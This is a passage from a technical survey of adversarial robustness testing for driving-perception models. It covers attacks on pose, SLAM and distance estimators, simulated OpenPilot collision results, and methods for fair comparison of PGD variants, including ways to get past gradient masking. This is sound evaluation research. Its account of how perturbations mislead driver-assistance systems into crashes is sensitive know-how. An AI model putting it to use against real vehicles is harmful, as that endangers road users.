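The yaw attack had a quarter of the untargeted attack's budget and a quarter of its steps, but caused more than five times the rotation error. The untargeted attack therefore fell far short of the worst case, probably because its objective, the training loss, can rise without the predicted pose changing much. The yaw attack is also limited, because reversing a small turn requires only a small change in yaw. An objective that pushes the yaw to the left or right would not have this limit.

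The attack on the whole pose adds the movement error to the rotation error without scaling either, so its result depends on the units used for each. This attack raised the rotation error by less than half as much as the yaw attack did.

This network's rotation and movement estimates are closely linked. Attacking only the yaw increased the movement error about fivefold, and attacking only the forward motion increased the rotation error more than the movement error. The depth and pose networks are much less closely linked, although they train together. At a budget of 4, perturbations made for one raised the other's error by at most 4%.

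Small rotation errors matter because a navigation system adds up the predicted movements to reconstruct a path. Suppose a car drives straight for 100 m, the camera takes a frame every metre, and each predicted turn is wrong by 0.1° in the same direction. By the end, the estimated heading is off by 10° and the estimated position is almost 9 m to one side. If the errors alternated in sign, they would nearly cancel. Chawla and colleagues' yaw attack added loops to the reconstructed path at a budget of only 1. At budgets of 2 and 4, the path no longer resembled the true one.

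### Localisation with a map

Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) also estimates a camera's path, but it builds a map along the way and uses it to correct the drift. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested GCN-SLAM on indoor videos from the TUM dataset. GCN-SLAM uses a neural network to pick out the image features to track.

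They assumed no access to the feature network, so they computed perturbations on an ordinary image classifier and fed the perturbed frames to GCN-SLAM. They report only the FGSM results in detail because PGD gave similar ones. For four of the recordings, the average position error and the share of frames in which the system lost track were:

| Recording | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.30 |
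|---|---|---|---|---|
| fr1_360 | 0.21 m, 0% | 0.30 m, 75.7% | 0.39 m, 75.8% | 0.72 m, 76.6% |
| fr1_room | 0.16 m, 0% | 0.52 m, 0% | 0.63 m, 38.5% | 0.67 m, 39.1% |
| fr1_desk | 0.02 m, 0% | 0.03 m, 0% | 0.04 m, 0% | 0.14 m, 0% |
| fr1_desk2 | 0.04 m, 0.2% | 0.06 m, 0% | 0.07 m, 0.6% | 0.97 m, 96.0% |

At a budget of 0.05 on fr1_360, the system loses track in three quarters of the frames, but the position error rises by only 9 cm. Gkeka and colleagues assign each untracked frame the last known position, so losing track adds little error if the camera stays near that position. The position error alone is therefore not enough to show this failure, and a fair report also needs the share of untracked frames.

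These budgets are large, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1, because 0.10 is then about 25 out of 255. The results can also depend on chance. When Gkeka and colleagues perturbed only the objects in fr1_desk2, the tracker lost 91.9% of the frames at a budget of 0.005 but none at 0.05 or 0.10. Tracking failures can start from one bad match between frames, so a single run at each budget is not enough to show a trend.

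The similar results for FGSM and PGD are weak evidence of which is stronger, because both attacks increased a classifier's loss, which has no direct connection to position error. PGD's extra steps therefore don't necessarily make the localisation worse. A white-box attack on the feature network might cause much larger errors.

### From a wrong estimate to unsafe driving

A driver-assistance system tracks objects over many frames instead of acting on a single prediction. It also plans a speed, limits its own commands and may have a separate emergency brake, so the same prediction error can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another.

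Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated an emergency brake that acts on the time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. For a car at 50 mph, their rules give 90% braking below 5.9 seconds, 95% below 3.9 seconds and full braking below 2.3 seconds. Suppose a vehicle at 30 mph cuts in 20 m ahead, and the brake relies on the attacked distance estimate. If the closing speed is still correct, the average errors at 0–20 m from the OpenPilot test would have these effects:

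| Attack | Estimated distance | Estimated time to collision | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 m | 2.2 s | Full |
| FGSM | 38.3 m | 4.3 s | 90% |
| CAP-Attack | 49.6 m | 5.5 s | 90% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.5 m | 6.1 s | None |

CAP-Attack's error is 11 m larger than FGSM's but leads to the same braking, while another 5 m of error eliminates it. The errors matter less at longer range. The braking would normally start about 53 m from the slower vehicle, and an 8 m overestimate would delay it by 0.9 seconds.

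Zhou and colleagues tested full driving runs by connecting OpenPilot to a driving simulator. A car at 60 mph approached a slower vehicle from 75 m behind, in 1,000 runs for each attack. They changed Auto-PGD's objective to increase the predicted distance, and limited it to five iterations so that it could keep up with the camera. The safety interventions were an emergency brake, limits on acceleration and a simulated driver. The numbers of runs that ended in a collision were:

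| Perturbation | No interventions | Interventions, brake with its own camera | Interventions, brake off or misled too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Auto-PGD, 5 iterations | 534 | 0 | 0 |
| CAP-Attack | 1,000 | 487 | 826 |

CAP-Attack is stronger here, but Auto-PGD caused larger errors in Chen and colleagues' test on recorded videos. Zhou and colleagues attribute Auto-PGD's failures mainly to the limit on iterations. That limit does not apply when a developer tests a model on stored images.

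The complete protection against Auto-PGD depends on an optimistic model of the driver. Zhou and colleagues' simulated driver notices a visibly altered camera image within a hundredth of a second and brakes 2.5 seconds later. This driver intervened in every Auto-PGD run, but a real driver may not be watching the screen.

In these simulations, overestimates of more than 10 m made the car accelerate suddenly and led to collisions. The gradient attacks in Chen and colleagues' table all cause an average error of more than 10 m when the lead vehicle is within 20 m, but none does at longer distances. The situation matters as much as the size of the error. When Zhou and colleagues applied their own perturbations at random times for at most 2.5 seconds, only 3.5% of runs ended in a collision.

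Combining the camera with radar reduced the distance error but did not prevent the collisions. The combined estimate is a weighted sum of the two sensors' estimates, so part of the camera's error always remains.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues looked more closely at which interventions help. They did not run PGD but added errors directly to the outputs of a newer OpenPilot version. The distance errors came from earlier attack results and rose from 10 m to 38 m as the car got closer. In a separate test, they changed the predicted curvature of the car's path by 3%. Without interventions, all 120 runs of each test ended in an accident. OpenPilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs with no added error, so the attacks did not cause every one of them. The interventions prevented these shares of the accidents:

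| Intervention | Distance error | Curvature error |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake using the attacked estimate | 19.17% | 40.00% |
| Driver alone, reacting after 2.5 s | 40.00% | 48.33% |
| Emergency brake with an independent sensor | 100% | 40.83% |
| Driver, command limits and independent brake | 100% | 53.33% |

The 40% figure for the driver alone is uncertain, because the accidents listed for those runs add up to only 52%. An independent sensor makes even a 38 m distance error harmless in these scenarios, but a steering error that looks much smaller still causes an accident in almost half of the runs. A car can leave its lane before a driver reacts, and braking only helps if it stops the car in time. When Chen, Xiao and colleagues shortened the driver's reaction time to one second, the driver alone prevented 77.5% of the accidents from curvature errors.

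An attack with a high success rate against a model can also have no effect on driving. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors. Against the detector alone, the attacks succeeded in 5.2% to 71.2% of cases. In simulated driving at 25 to 35 mph, the car never ran a stop sign, because the detectors still detected the sign often enough for the tracker to register it before the car had to brake. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole driving system, which raised the violation rate by about 70%.

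Tracking may protect less against distance errors than against missed detections. If an attack hides a sign in 60% of frames, independently each time, the chance of hiding it in ten frames in a row is only 0.6%, so the tracker will almost certainly get at least one detection. But if an attack adds 15 m to the distance in every frame, averaging the frames still gives an error of 15 m. Zhou and colleagues tested their attack on a real car, using a copy of the model that did not control the vehicle, and it raised the predicted distance by an average of 15.3 m across their driving scenarios. Robustness tests on video should therefore report how long an error lasts and whether it stays in the same direction, as well as its average size.

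## What makes a comparison of variants fair?

A comparison of PGD variants is fair when only the update rule can explain why one finds larger errors than another. Otherwise, the variant that finds larger errors may have had a larger budget, more iterations or a step size that happened to suit the model. Chen and colleagues don't state these settings for their distance test, so any of the three could explain its results.

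### What to hold equal

Every variant has to search the same set of allowed perturbations, so the perturbation budget, norm and pixel scale must match. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which proposes a way to detect adversarial examples, lists each attack's objective, budget, number of steps, step size and starting point in a table that other papers could usefully copy. But its standard tests follow the settings of earlier work, which give FGSM a budget of 0.05 and PGD a budget of 0.02. These settings are acceptable for comparing detectors that all face the same attacks, but not for judging whether FGSM or PGD is stronger.

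The variants should also attack the same images from the same starting points. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) matches the clean image, budget, random seed and, where possible, starting perturbation for each pair of model and image. It also runs two attacks with budgets set differently, and excludes them from the controlled comparison.

Matching the objective and the step-size rule also matters, as Antoniou and colleagues found with an attack that switches between several objectives during a run. With a fixed step of ε/4, it was stronger than the rival attack GAMA-PGD on only 4 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks. That comparison combined a better objective with a worse schedule, because GAMA-PGD reduces its step size during the run. When they gave their attack the same schedule, it was stronger on 11 networks and tied on two.

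A fair comparison gives each variant the same total number of gradient evaluations, including those used in restarts. Gowal and colleagues gave each attack the same product of steps and restarts, so an attack with nine objectives had a ninth as many restarts for each objective. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) also counts a forward and a backward pass for each step, but finds that much of the computation is redundant from one step to the next. An attack that reused earlier results could therefore need less computation than its number of steps suggests, and evaluators would need to count the computation in each layer.

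Finally, each variant should return the best image it found. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, showed that some implementations return the last image even when an earlier one was better. In the two-pixel example, returning the last image reversed the ranking of plain PGD and PGD with momentum.

### Why equal step sizes are not equal treatment

The same nominal step size can move pixels by different amounts in different variants, so using it for all of them does not by itself make a comparison fair. Suppose each attack takes 50 steps with a nominal step size of ε/10. A pixel can travel up to 5ε with a fixed step, about 2.6ε with cosine decay from ε/10 to 0, and only about 1.3ε with square-root decay. Each pixel's allowed range is 2ε wide, so under square-root decay a pixel that starts near one edge cannot reach the other. An RMSProp-style attack without bias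 correction takes a first step about 3.2 times the nominal size when β is 0.9.

A fair comparison requires tuning the step size and any decay factor separately for each variant, with equal effort. If one attack is tuned over 50 trial settings and another over three, the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of variant, so a new attack can look like an improvement simply because the old one wasn't tuned. On a CIFAR-10 network by Zhang and colleagues, a published attack with 1,000 sign steps reduced accuracy to 56.53%. Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD reduced it to 54.05% with 20 runs of 50 steps, the same number of gradient evaluations. The gap of about 2.5 points is three times APGD's average gain over fixed-step PGD with momentum in Croce and Hein's cross-entropy tests.

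The evaluator should tune on images that are not in the test set. The setting that scores best on a set of images usually does so partly by luck, and luck is likely to play a larger part when more settings are tried. Tuning on the test images would therefore favour variants with more parameters to tune. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) chooses all its settings on separate data, in phases, fixing the best settings from each phase before starting the next. This saves time but can miss good combinations, since the best step size in PGD depends on the amount of momentum.

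That study also tunes the perturbation budget to maximize successful attacks per second. A robustness test measures how well a model withstands attacks within a given budget, so the budget must stay fixed.

### How AttackBench compares attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is a common benchmark for gradient-based attacks on image classifiers. It covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code. All of them were run on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. Every implementation kept its default settings, so the benchmark compares the attacks as people download them.

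Each attack accesses the network through a wrapper that counts forward and backward passes separately. The limit is 2,000 passes per image, or 1,000 gradient evaluations. Past that limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code keeps running without making progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found, even if the attack returns a different one.

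Counting iterations would have been less fair than counting passes, because some implementations of two attacks run two backward passes per iteration when one is enough. Running times would mostly have reflected differences in software. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, two implementations of APGD used nearly the same number of passes, but one took 264 seconds and the other 712.

#### From budgets to a score

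Some attacks in the benchmark search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, while PGD and its variants work within a fixed budget. To compare the two kinds, Cinà and colleagues ran each fixed-budget attack ten times per image with different budgets. Under ℓ∞, the search starts with a budget of 1/255. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has found one budget that fails and one that succeeds, then narrows the gap between them. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each run gets about 100 steps.

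The result is the smallest successful budget for each image. Cinà and colleagues use these budgets to plot robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly, against the budget ε. The curve begins at the clean accuracy and falls as ε grows. A stronger attack makes it fall sooner, so the area under the curve is smaller.

Nobody knows the true smallest budget for each image, so they use the smallest one that any of the attacks found. These values give a reference curve, which reaches zero at a budget called ε₀. The score of attack i on one network, its local optimality, is

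ξᵢ = (ρε₀ − Aᵢ) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the clean accuracy, Aᵢ is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the reference curve. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. The average over all networks is the attack's global optimality.

In a constructed example, a network classifies four images correctly, and the smallest budgets found by any attack are 1, 2, 3 and 4, in units of 1/255. One attack finds 1, 3, 3 and 6. Here ε₀ is 4, and each area is the average budget, with anything above 4 counted as 4. The reference area is 2.5 and the attack's area is 2.75, so the attack's score is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5), or 0.83.

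If the last image were much harder, the reference might need a budget of 20 for it and the attack 22. The attack's results on the other three images would be the same as before, but its score would rise to (20 − 6.75)/(20 − 6.5), or 0.98. One very robust image can therefore push all the scores towards 1, so even a gap of a few points near the top of the ranking may be important.

#### How the PGD variants ranked

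The Cinà and colleagues ranking for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ includes these attacks, with scores in per cent:

| Attack and implementation | Global optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD, original code | 97.6 | 629 | 584 |
| APGD, original code | 97.5 | 775 | 755 |
| Basic iterative method, Foolbox | 94.6 | 999 | 989 |
| PGD, AdvLib | 93.2 | 1,000 | 990 |
| APGD, ART | 77.5 | 1,037 | 504 |
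| FGSM, TorchAttacks | 62.9 | 40 | 20 |

Targeted APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. For a distance estimator, the closest equivalent is to run the attack once to raise the estimate and once to lower it.

Across five networks, APGD in its original code beat AdvLib's PGD by an average of 4.3 points while using about a quarter fewer passes. More than half of that lead comes from one network, whose defence obscures its gradients. APGD scored 93.2% on that network and PGD scored 81.9%. On the other four, the average lead was 2.5 points.

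The differences between versions of PGD are larger. The Cinà and colleagues appendix gives these scores for PGD from five libraries on three of the networks:

| Library | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network | Network with obscured gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.9 | 95.9 | 81.9 |
| Foolbox | 95.4 | 94.6 | 76.0 |
| TorchAttacks | 88.6 | 97.8 | 80.9 |
| DeepRobust | 86.0 | 97.9 | 81.7 |
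| ART | 77.4 | 96.8 | 86.6 |

The five versions of PGD each used about 1,000 forward passes, but their scores on the undefended network differ by almost 20 points. ART's version is the weakest on that network and the strongest on the one with obscured gradients. They all follow the same basic method, so the differences probably come from default settings such as the step size. APGD's original code scored higher than every version of PGD on all five CIFAR-10 networks, which is better evidence for APGD than its average lead.

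An attack's implementation can also lower its score. ART's APGD scored 20 points less than the original, and Cinà and colleagues found a similar problem under an ℓ1 budget, where it scored 26% instead of 90.9%. They traced this to a default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the passes before the search could reach smaller budgets. The low score reflects how ART's version performed within that search and doesn't prove that it is weak at a single fixed budget.

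On ImageNet, the basic iterative method scored 98.0% and AdvLib's APGD scored 97.0%, but the original APGD code scored only 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib uses the DLR objective by default, while the original code uses cross-entropy. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two APGD implementations averaged within 1.3 points of each other on CIFAR-10.

Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors and describe three, each of which crashes the attack. One occurs when some of an attack's starting points don't fool the network, one when a label equals the number of classes, and one during projection. In their tables, TorchAttacks' APGD made one forward pass on the undefended network, computed no gradients and succeeded on only 5.2% of images, presumably those the network already misclassified. By the formula its score should be about 0, but the appendix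 lists 66.0%. The scores of failed attacks are therefore unreliable. The leading PGD variants are probably unaffected, since each succeeded on at least 99.9% of images.

The top attacks often reduce their step size during the run, and Cinà and colleagues credit this for part of the attacks' success. But the attacks differ in many other ways, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of reducing the step size.

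### Scoring errors in metres

AttackBench covers only classifiers, where an attack on an image either succeeds or fails. It gives every attack the same limits, counts the passes each attack uses, and saves each attack's best iterate. These practices apply directly to regression, but AttackBench's score does not, because an error in predicted distance can have any size.

The choice of score can decide which variant wins. In a hypothetical test with ten images, variant A adds 5 m of error to each image, while variant B adds 1 m to eight of them and 20 m to the other two. Variant A wins on mean added error, 5 m to 4.8 m, but variant B wins on maximum added error, 20 m to 5 m.

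| Score | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 5.0 m | 4.8 m |
| Median error | 5 m | 1 m |
| 90th percentile | 5 m | 20 m |
| Images with an error above 10 m | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Variant A causes a higher mean error, but variant B causes more large errors. If an error of 5 m is harmless and one of 20 m causes a crash, B exposes the more important weakness.

The mean error over all images changes little when one image is added or removed, so it suits a general comparison of variants. An upper quantile describes the worst cases. For example, only 5% of images have an error above the 95th percentile. Estimating that percentile needs a large test set, because with 100 images it depends on about five of them.

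The share of images on which an attack exceeds a safety threshold is the easiest score to connect to a real consequence, but it depends heavily on the threshold. At 4 m, variant A exceeds the threshold on all ten images and variant B on two, while at 21 m neither exceeds it on any image. The evaluator should choose the threshold from the needs of the application before seeing the results, and also plot the share for a range of thresholds.

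All these scores are for one budget, and the ranking may change with ε. At very small budgets, most models are nearly linear inside the box, so well-tuned variants should find almost the same errors. Differences appear when the box is large enough for the model to be clearly nonlinear inside it, and a plot of mean error against ε shows where this happens. A higher curve on this plot means a stronger attack, whereas a lower curve does in AttackBench's accuracy plots.

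AttackBench's score can also apply to regression if an attack counts as successful once the error reaches a safety threshold, such as 10 m. The evaluator then searches for the smallest budget that causes an error of at least 10 m on each image. This works well if only one threshold matters, but an error of 9.9 m counts as a failure, and an error of 30 m counts the same as one of 10 m.

Error should also be plotted against the number of gradient evaluations, because one variant may be ahead after 10 evaluations and another after 100. For a fixed-step attack, one long run gives the whole curve, since the best error after 10 steps is the same whether or not the run continues. This doesn't hold for cosine decay or APGD, whose step sizes depend on the planned length of the run. Their steps are still large after 10 steps of a 100-step run, so each point on their curves needs a separate run of that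 length.

### The largest error that any variant found

AttackBench's reference can be adapted to regression as well. For each image i, take the largest error that any variant found at the given budget, and call it eᵢ*. A variant's score is then its total error divided by the total of these references:

S = Σᵢ eᵢ / Σᵢ eᵢ*.

This score adapts AttackBench's idea and is not an established metric. In the ten-image case, the references are 5 m for eight images and 20 m for two, or 80 m in total. Variant A scores 50/80, or 62.5%, and variant B scores 48/80, or 60%. Each misses more than a third of the error that the two found between them, which can't be seen from their nearly equal means of 5.0 and 4.8 m.

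Averaging the ratio eᵢ/eᵢ* over the images would give very different figures, 85% for A and 36% for B. This average gives an image whose largest error is 2 cm the same weight as one whose largest error is 20 m. Dividing the totals avoids this. An evaluator has to state which method they use.

In earlier work on classifiers, Gowal and colleagues kept the worst adversarial example that any of their three attacks found for each image. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier was 88.18% under the combined attacks and 88.21% under the best single attack, a difference of about three images in 10,000. The other attacks therefore found very little that the best one had missed.

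The best-of-all reference depends on which variants are tested, and adding a stronger one lowers the scores of the others. A high score may also mean only that all the variants failed in the same way. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* avoids this problem for classifiers by modifying the network slightly so that an adversarial example is certain to exist for every image. A best-of-all reference offers no such guarantee, so an evaluator should also report the errors in metres.

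### Pairs, seeds and models

Images differ far more in difficulty than good attacks differ in strength, so it is better to compare two variants image by image than to compare their averages. Suppose one variant produces errors of 2, 8, 15 and 31 m on four images, and another produces errors of 2.5, 8.6, 15.4 and 31.5 m on the same images. The averages are 14.0 and 14.5 m. The four differences are 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 m, and their mean has a standard error of only 0.04 m, so the second variant is consistently stronger on these images. If the two sets of errors had come from different images, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be about 8.8 m, and the 0.5 m gap could easily be due to chance.

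Pairing can also show that an apparent lead is not real. In the ten-image case, A beats B by 4 m on each of eight images and loses by 15 m on each of the other two. The average difference is 0.2 m with a standard error of 2.5 m, so there is no reason to prefer A on the mean.

A bootstrap extends this to threshold shares and to quantiles, which have no simple formula for their standard error. The evaluator draws a new set of images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the variants. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences give a confidence interval. With video, the evaluator should draw whole recordings instead of single frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

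Random starts add another source of variation. Antoniou and colleagues removed it from their comparison of objectives by starting PGD at the clean image. That works with a signed objective on a distance estimator, but squared error measured from the clean prediction has zero gradient at that point. The alternative is to repeat the test with several random seeds and average the results for each image. Keeping the largest error from five seeds would instead make them five restarts, so an attack described as using 100 gradient evaluations would have used 500.

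A fair comparison needs several models because one unusual model can determine the average. With matched schedules, Antoniou and colleagues' attack beat GAMA-PGD by an average of 0.13 points across 15 models, but one model accounted for more than half of the total gain. A comparison should therefore report each model's result alongside the average. Testing more images on one model narrows the confidence interval for that model but doesn't show whether the result holds for others.

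### An example protocol with 100 gradient evaluations

The following design uses stored images to compare plain, scheduled, momentum and RMSProp-style PGD on models that estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. The numbers in it are reasonable choices rather than standard values.

1. **Choose the scores in advance.** The main score is the mean error at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, measured from the true distance. The 95th percentile and the share of images with an error above 10 m are secondary.
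2. **Choose the models.** Use at least three, including one trained on adversarial examples.
3. **Separate the images.** Use 200 images for tuning and 1,000 for the test, from different recordings.
4. **Divide the gradient evaluations.** Spend 50 on raising the estimate and 50 on lowering it, both from the same random start. Check the final image of each run with one extra forward pass, keep the best iterate in each direction, and take the larger error.
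5. **Tune each variant.** Try 24 settings per variant and model at the main budget, with step sizes from ε/25 to 2ε. Choose the setting with the highest mean error on the tuning images. If the best step size is at the end of the range, extend the range for every variant.
6. **Run the test.** Use five random starts per image, the same ones for all variants, and average each image's error over them. Repeat at budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, keeping the step size at the same fraction of ε.

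The lower limit of ε/25 is the smallest fixed step that can move a pixel across the whole box in 50 steps. Each decay factor can be 0.5 or 0.9. A variant without a decay factor gets 24 step sizes, one with a single decay factor gets 12, and one with two gets 6, so every variant has 24 combinations of settings.

Comparing the four variants with each other shows which is strongest, but not how their components work together. Eight runs cover every combination:

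| Run | Step size | Momentum | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain | Fixed | No | Sign |
| 2. Scheduled | Cosine decay | No | Sign |
| 3. Momentum | Fixed | Yes | Sign |
| 4. RMSProp-style | Fixed | No | RMSProp |
| 5. All three components | Cosine decay | Yes | RMSProp |
| 6. All except the schedule | Fixed | Yes | RMSProp |
| 7. All except momentum | Cosine decay | No | RMSProp |
| 8. All except RMSProp | Cosine decay | Yes | Sign |

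Momentum here is a running average of past gradients. Runs 3 and 8 take its sign, while runs 5 and 6 divide it by the RMS gradient, as Adam does. All RMSProp-style runs use bias correction.

Each component now has four direct tests in which only that component and the tuned settings change. For momentum, comparing run 3 with run 1 measures the gain from adding it to plain PGD, and comparing run 5 with run 7 measures the loss from removing it when the other two components are present. If the first difference is 0.8 m and the second is 0.1 m, the schedule and the scaling already provide most of what momentum adds. Testing momentum only on plain PGD would then overestimate its value in a complete attack. The other two tests add momentum to the schedule alone (run 8 against run 2) and to the scaling alone (run 6 against run 4), which shows which component overlaps with momentum.

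For each run and model, tuning takes 480,000 gradient evaluations and testing takes 500,000 at each budget. All eight runs at four budgets take about 20 million evaluations per model. Testing only the main budget reduces this to about 8 million, and running only the first four variants halves either total.

A comparison should report every score for each model, also showing overestimates and underestimates separately, and give a bootstrap interval for each paired difference. It should also list the chosen settings and the error for every image. Cinà and colleagues store their results per image and identify each image by a digital fingerprint, so a new attack can join the ranking without anyone rerunning the old ones. This also works here, since adding a variant only requires updating the largest error on each image and recalculating the scores.

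## When does a small error mean that the attack failed?

PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. Suppose the largest error it caused in a distance estimator was 0.3 m. Either no perturbation within the budget causes a larger error, or the attack missed the ones that do, and the results table would look the same in both cases.

Many published defences have turned out to be the second case. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine classifier defences from a single conference. Seven relied on misleading gradients, and better-designed attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Pintor and colleagues re-tested defensive distillation, an older defence that had kept 95% accuracy under attack in its original evaluation. After they repaired the gradient computation, accuracy fell to 1%.

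Gradient masking means that the model's gradients are useless to an attack even though harmful perturbations still exist. A regression model can mask its gradients even if it has no defence, for example by limiting or rounding its output.

### Nearly flat is not the same as zero

On a nearly flat objective, the slopes are tiny but still point in a useful direction. With a stabilising constant of 10⁻⁸ in the RMSProp-style update and the same slope at every step, a pixel moves as follows:

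| Slope | Raw gradient step | Sign step | RMSProp-style step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α | α | α |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000001α | α | 0.99α |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00000001α | α | 0.5α |
| 10⁻¹² | almost 0 | α | 0.0001α |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A better update rule can therefore make a failing attack succeed on a nearly flat objective. The original evaluation of a defence by Yu and colleagues used PGD with raw gradients. When Pintor and colleagues repeated it with normalised gradients and doubled the steps to 100, accuracy fell from 77% to 1%.

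None of these rules moves a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero. Momentum built up earlier can carry the image across a flat region, but a run that starts there has no momentum. A random start helps only if the flat region is smaller than the allowed set, as it usually is when a squared-error attack starts from the clean prediction.

Limited numerical precision can round a tiny gradient to exactly zero. Classifiers compute exponentials of the form e^−λ when they turn scores into probabilities. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a computer rounds e^−λ to zero once λ exceeds about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes the effect in networks that detect filled-in bubbles on ballots. On one ResNet-20, all 1,000 bubble images tested had a gradient of exactly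 zero at the first PGD step, because the network was so confident that its probabilities had rounded to 1 and 0. A linear model trained on the same data had no zero gradients on these images.

### Limited and rounded outputs

Some depth networks keep their output in range with a sigmoid, for example d = 80 · σ(z) metres, where z is the unrestricted value before the sigmoid. At z = 10 the prediction is 79.996 m and its slope in z is only 0.0036 m, which is still enough for a sign step. Above about z = 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds σ(z) to 1 and the computed slope is zero. PGD then fails to lower the estimate, which makes it look as though the estimate cannot be lowered.

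Attacking z instead of d solves this problem. Since d always rises with z, the perturbation that lowers z the most also lowers d the most. Pintor and colleagues fixed the test of defensive distillation in the same way, by using the scores the network computes before turning them into probabilities.

A hard limit on the output causes the same problem. If a model's raw estimate is 95 m but the software reports at most 80 m, small changes to the image leave the output at 80 m and the gradient at zero. An attack on the raw estimate can bring it below 80 m, where the reported distance starts to change. The evaluator should still measure the error in the reported distance. The limit makes the model robust in one direction, because no perturbation can raise the reported distance above 80 m.

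Rounding a distance to the nearest 0.1 m makes the gradient zero everywhere except at the jumps between rounded values, so no update rule can help. Rounding the input has the same effect. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) gives the example of a network that first reduces the number of brightness levels in the image.

### Processing steps without a usable gradient

Athalye and colleagues handle such steps with the Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the model unchanged in the forward pass but replaces the step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For rounding, the approximation can be the identity function, since a rounded value is close to the original. The gradients are then slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Using the approximation in both passes worked much worse, or not at all, against some of the defences they tested.

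*Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) applied BPDA to optical flow. It tested two defences that look for a printed patch in the image and then darken or paint over it. In one of them, clipping caused most of the loss of gradient, because it set any pixel darkened below zero to zero and removed that pixel's gradient. On the FlowNetC network, both defences stopped a standard patch attack, but neither stopped an attack that took the defence into account. On the other six networks, the defences made the flow estimates less robust. They also increased the error on clean images, for example from 0.61 to 1.55 pixels on the GMA network.

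Scheurer and colleagues tried both sign steps and ordinary gradient descent. Both needed approximate gradients and an extra term in the objective for areas where the approximation was still zero.

Steps after the network can also block the gradient. For example, a driving system might discard a distance estimate when its confidence that a vehicle is present falls below 0.5. An attack on the distance alone does not account for this threshold, so it may produce a large error that the system then discards. Adding the confidence to the attack's objective would avoid this.

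### Randomness in the model

Some models add noise to their inputs or internal layers, so the same image gives a different output and gradient each time. Suppose a pixel's true gradient is 1, but the noise added to it has a standard deviation of 10. A sign step then moves the pixel the right way only 54% of the time. Averaging 25 gradients before taking the sign raises this to 69%. Athalye and colleagues call this averaging Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

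Momentum helps somewhat because it averages gradients from successive steps, although the image changes between steps. RMSProp-style scaling alone does not help, because it shortens the steps for pixels with noisy gradients without correcting their direction. EOT with 25 samples needs 25 gradient evaluations per step, and anyone comparing attacks has to count them.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) measured how adding noise to the weights of ImageNet classifiers affected robustness, with an attack budget of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, the noise appeared to raise accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack used expectation over transformation (EOT), the noisy network's accuracy was 44.5%, so it was less robust than the network without noise.

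When a regression model's predictions are random, keeping the best iterate can also make the error look too large. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m affects each prediction, the largest of 100 predictions is on average about 1.25 m above the mean, even if the attack has no effect. The evaluator should run the model on the chosen image several more times with fresh noise and report the average error.

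### An objective that does not match the reported error

PGD can also raise its objective without raising the reported error. A more efficient update rule does not help in that case, because it only raises the same objective faster. This mismatch may be why Auto-PGD did so little damage to the stop-sign detector in Chen and colleagues' tests.

Pintor and colleagues ran APGD with two objectives against the same defences, and the results depended heavily on the objective. Against defensive distillation, cross-entropy left accuracy at 99%, while the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) reduced it to 0%. Against Yu and colleagues' defence, accuracy was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR.

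An evaluator can distinguish this problem from masked gradients by plotting the objective and the reported error at every step. If the objective rises but the error does not, the attack is maximizing the wrong objective. If neither rises, the evaluator should check the gradients first.

### Checks that can expose a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masked gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) expanded them into a longer checklist, and Pintor and colleagues later built automatic tests for six kinds of failure. All of this work was developed for classifiers, but most of the logic also applies to errors measured in metres.

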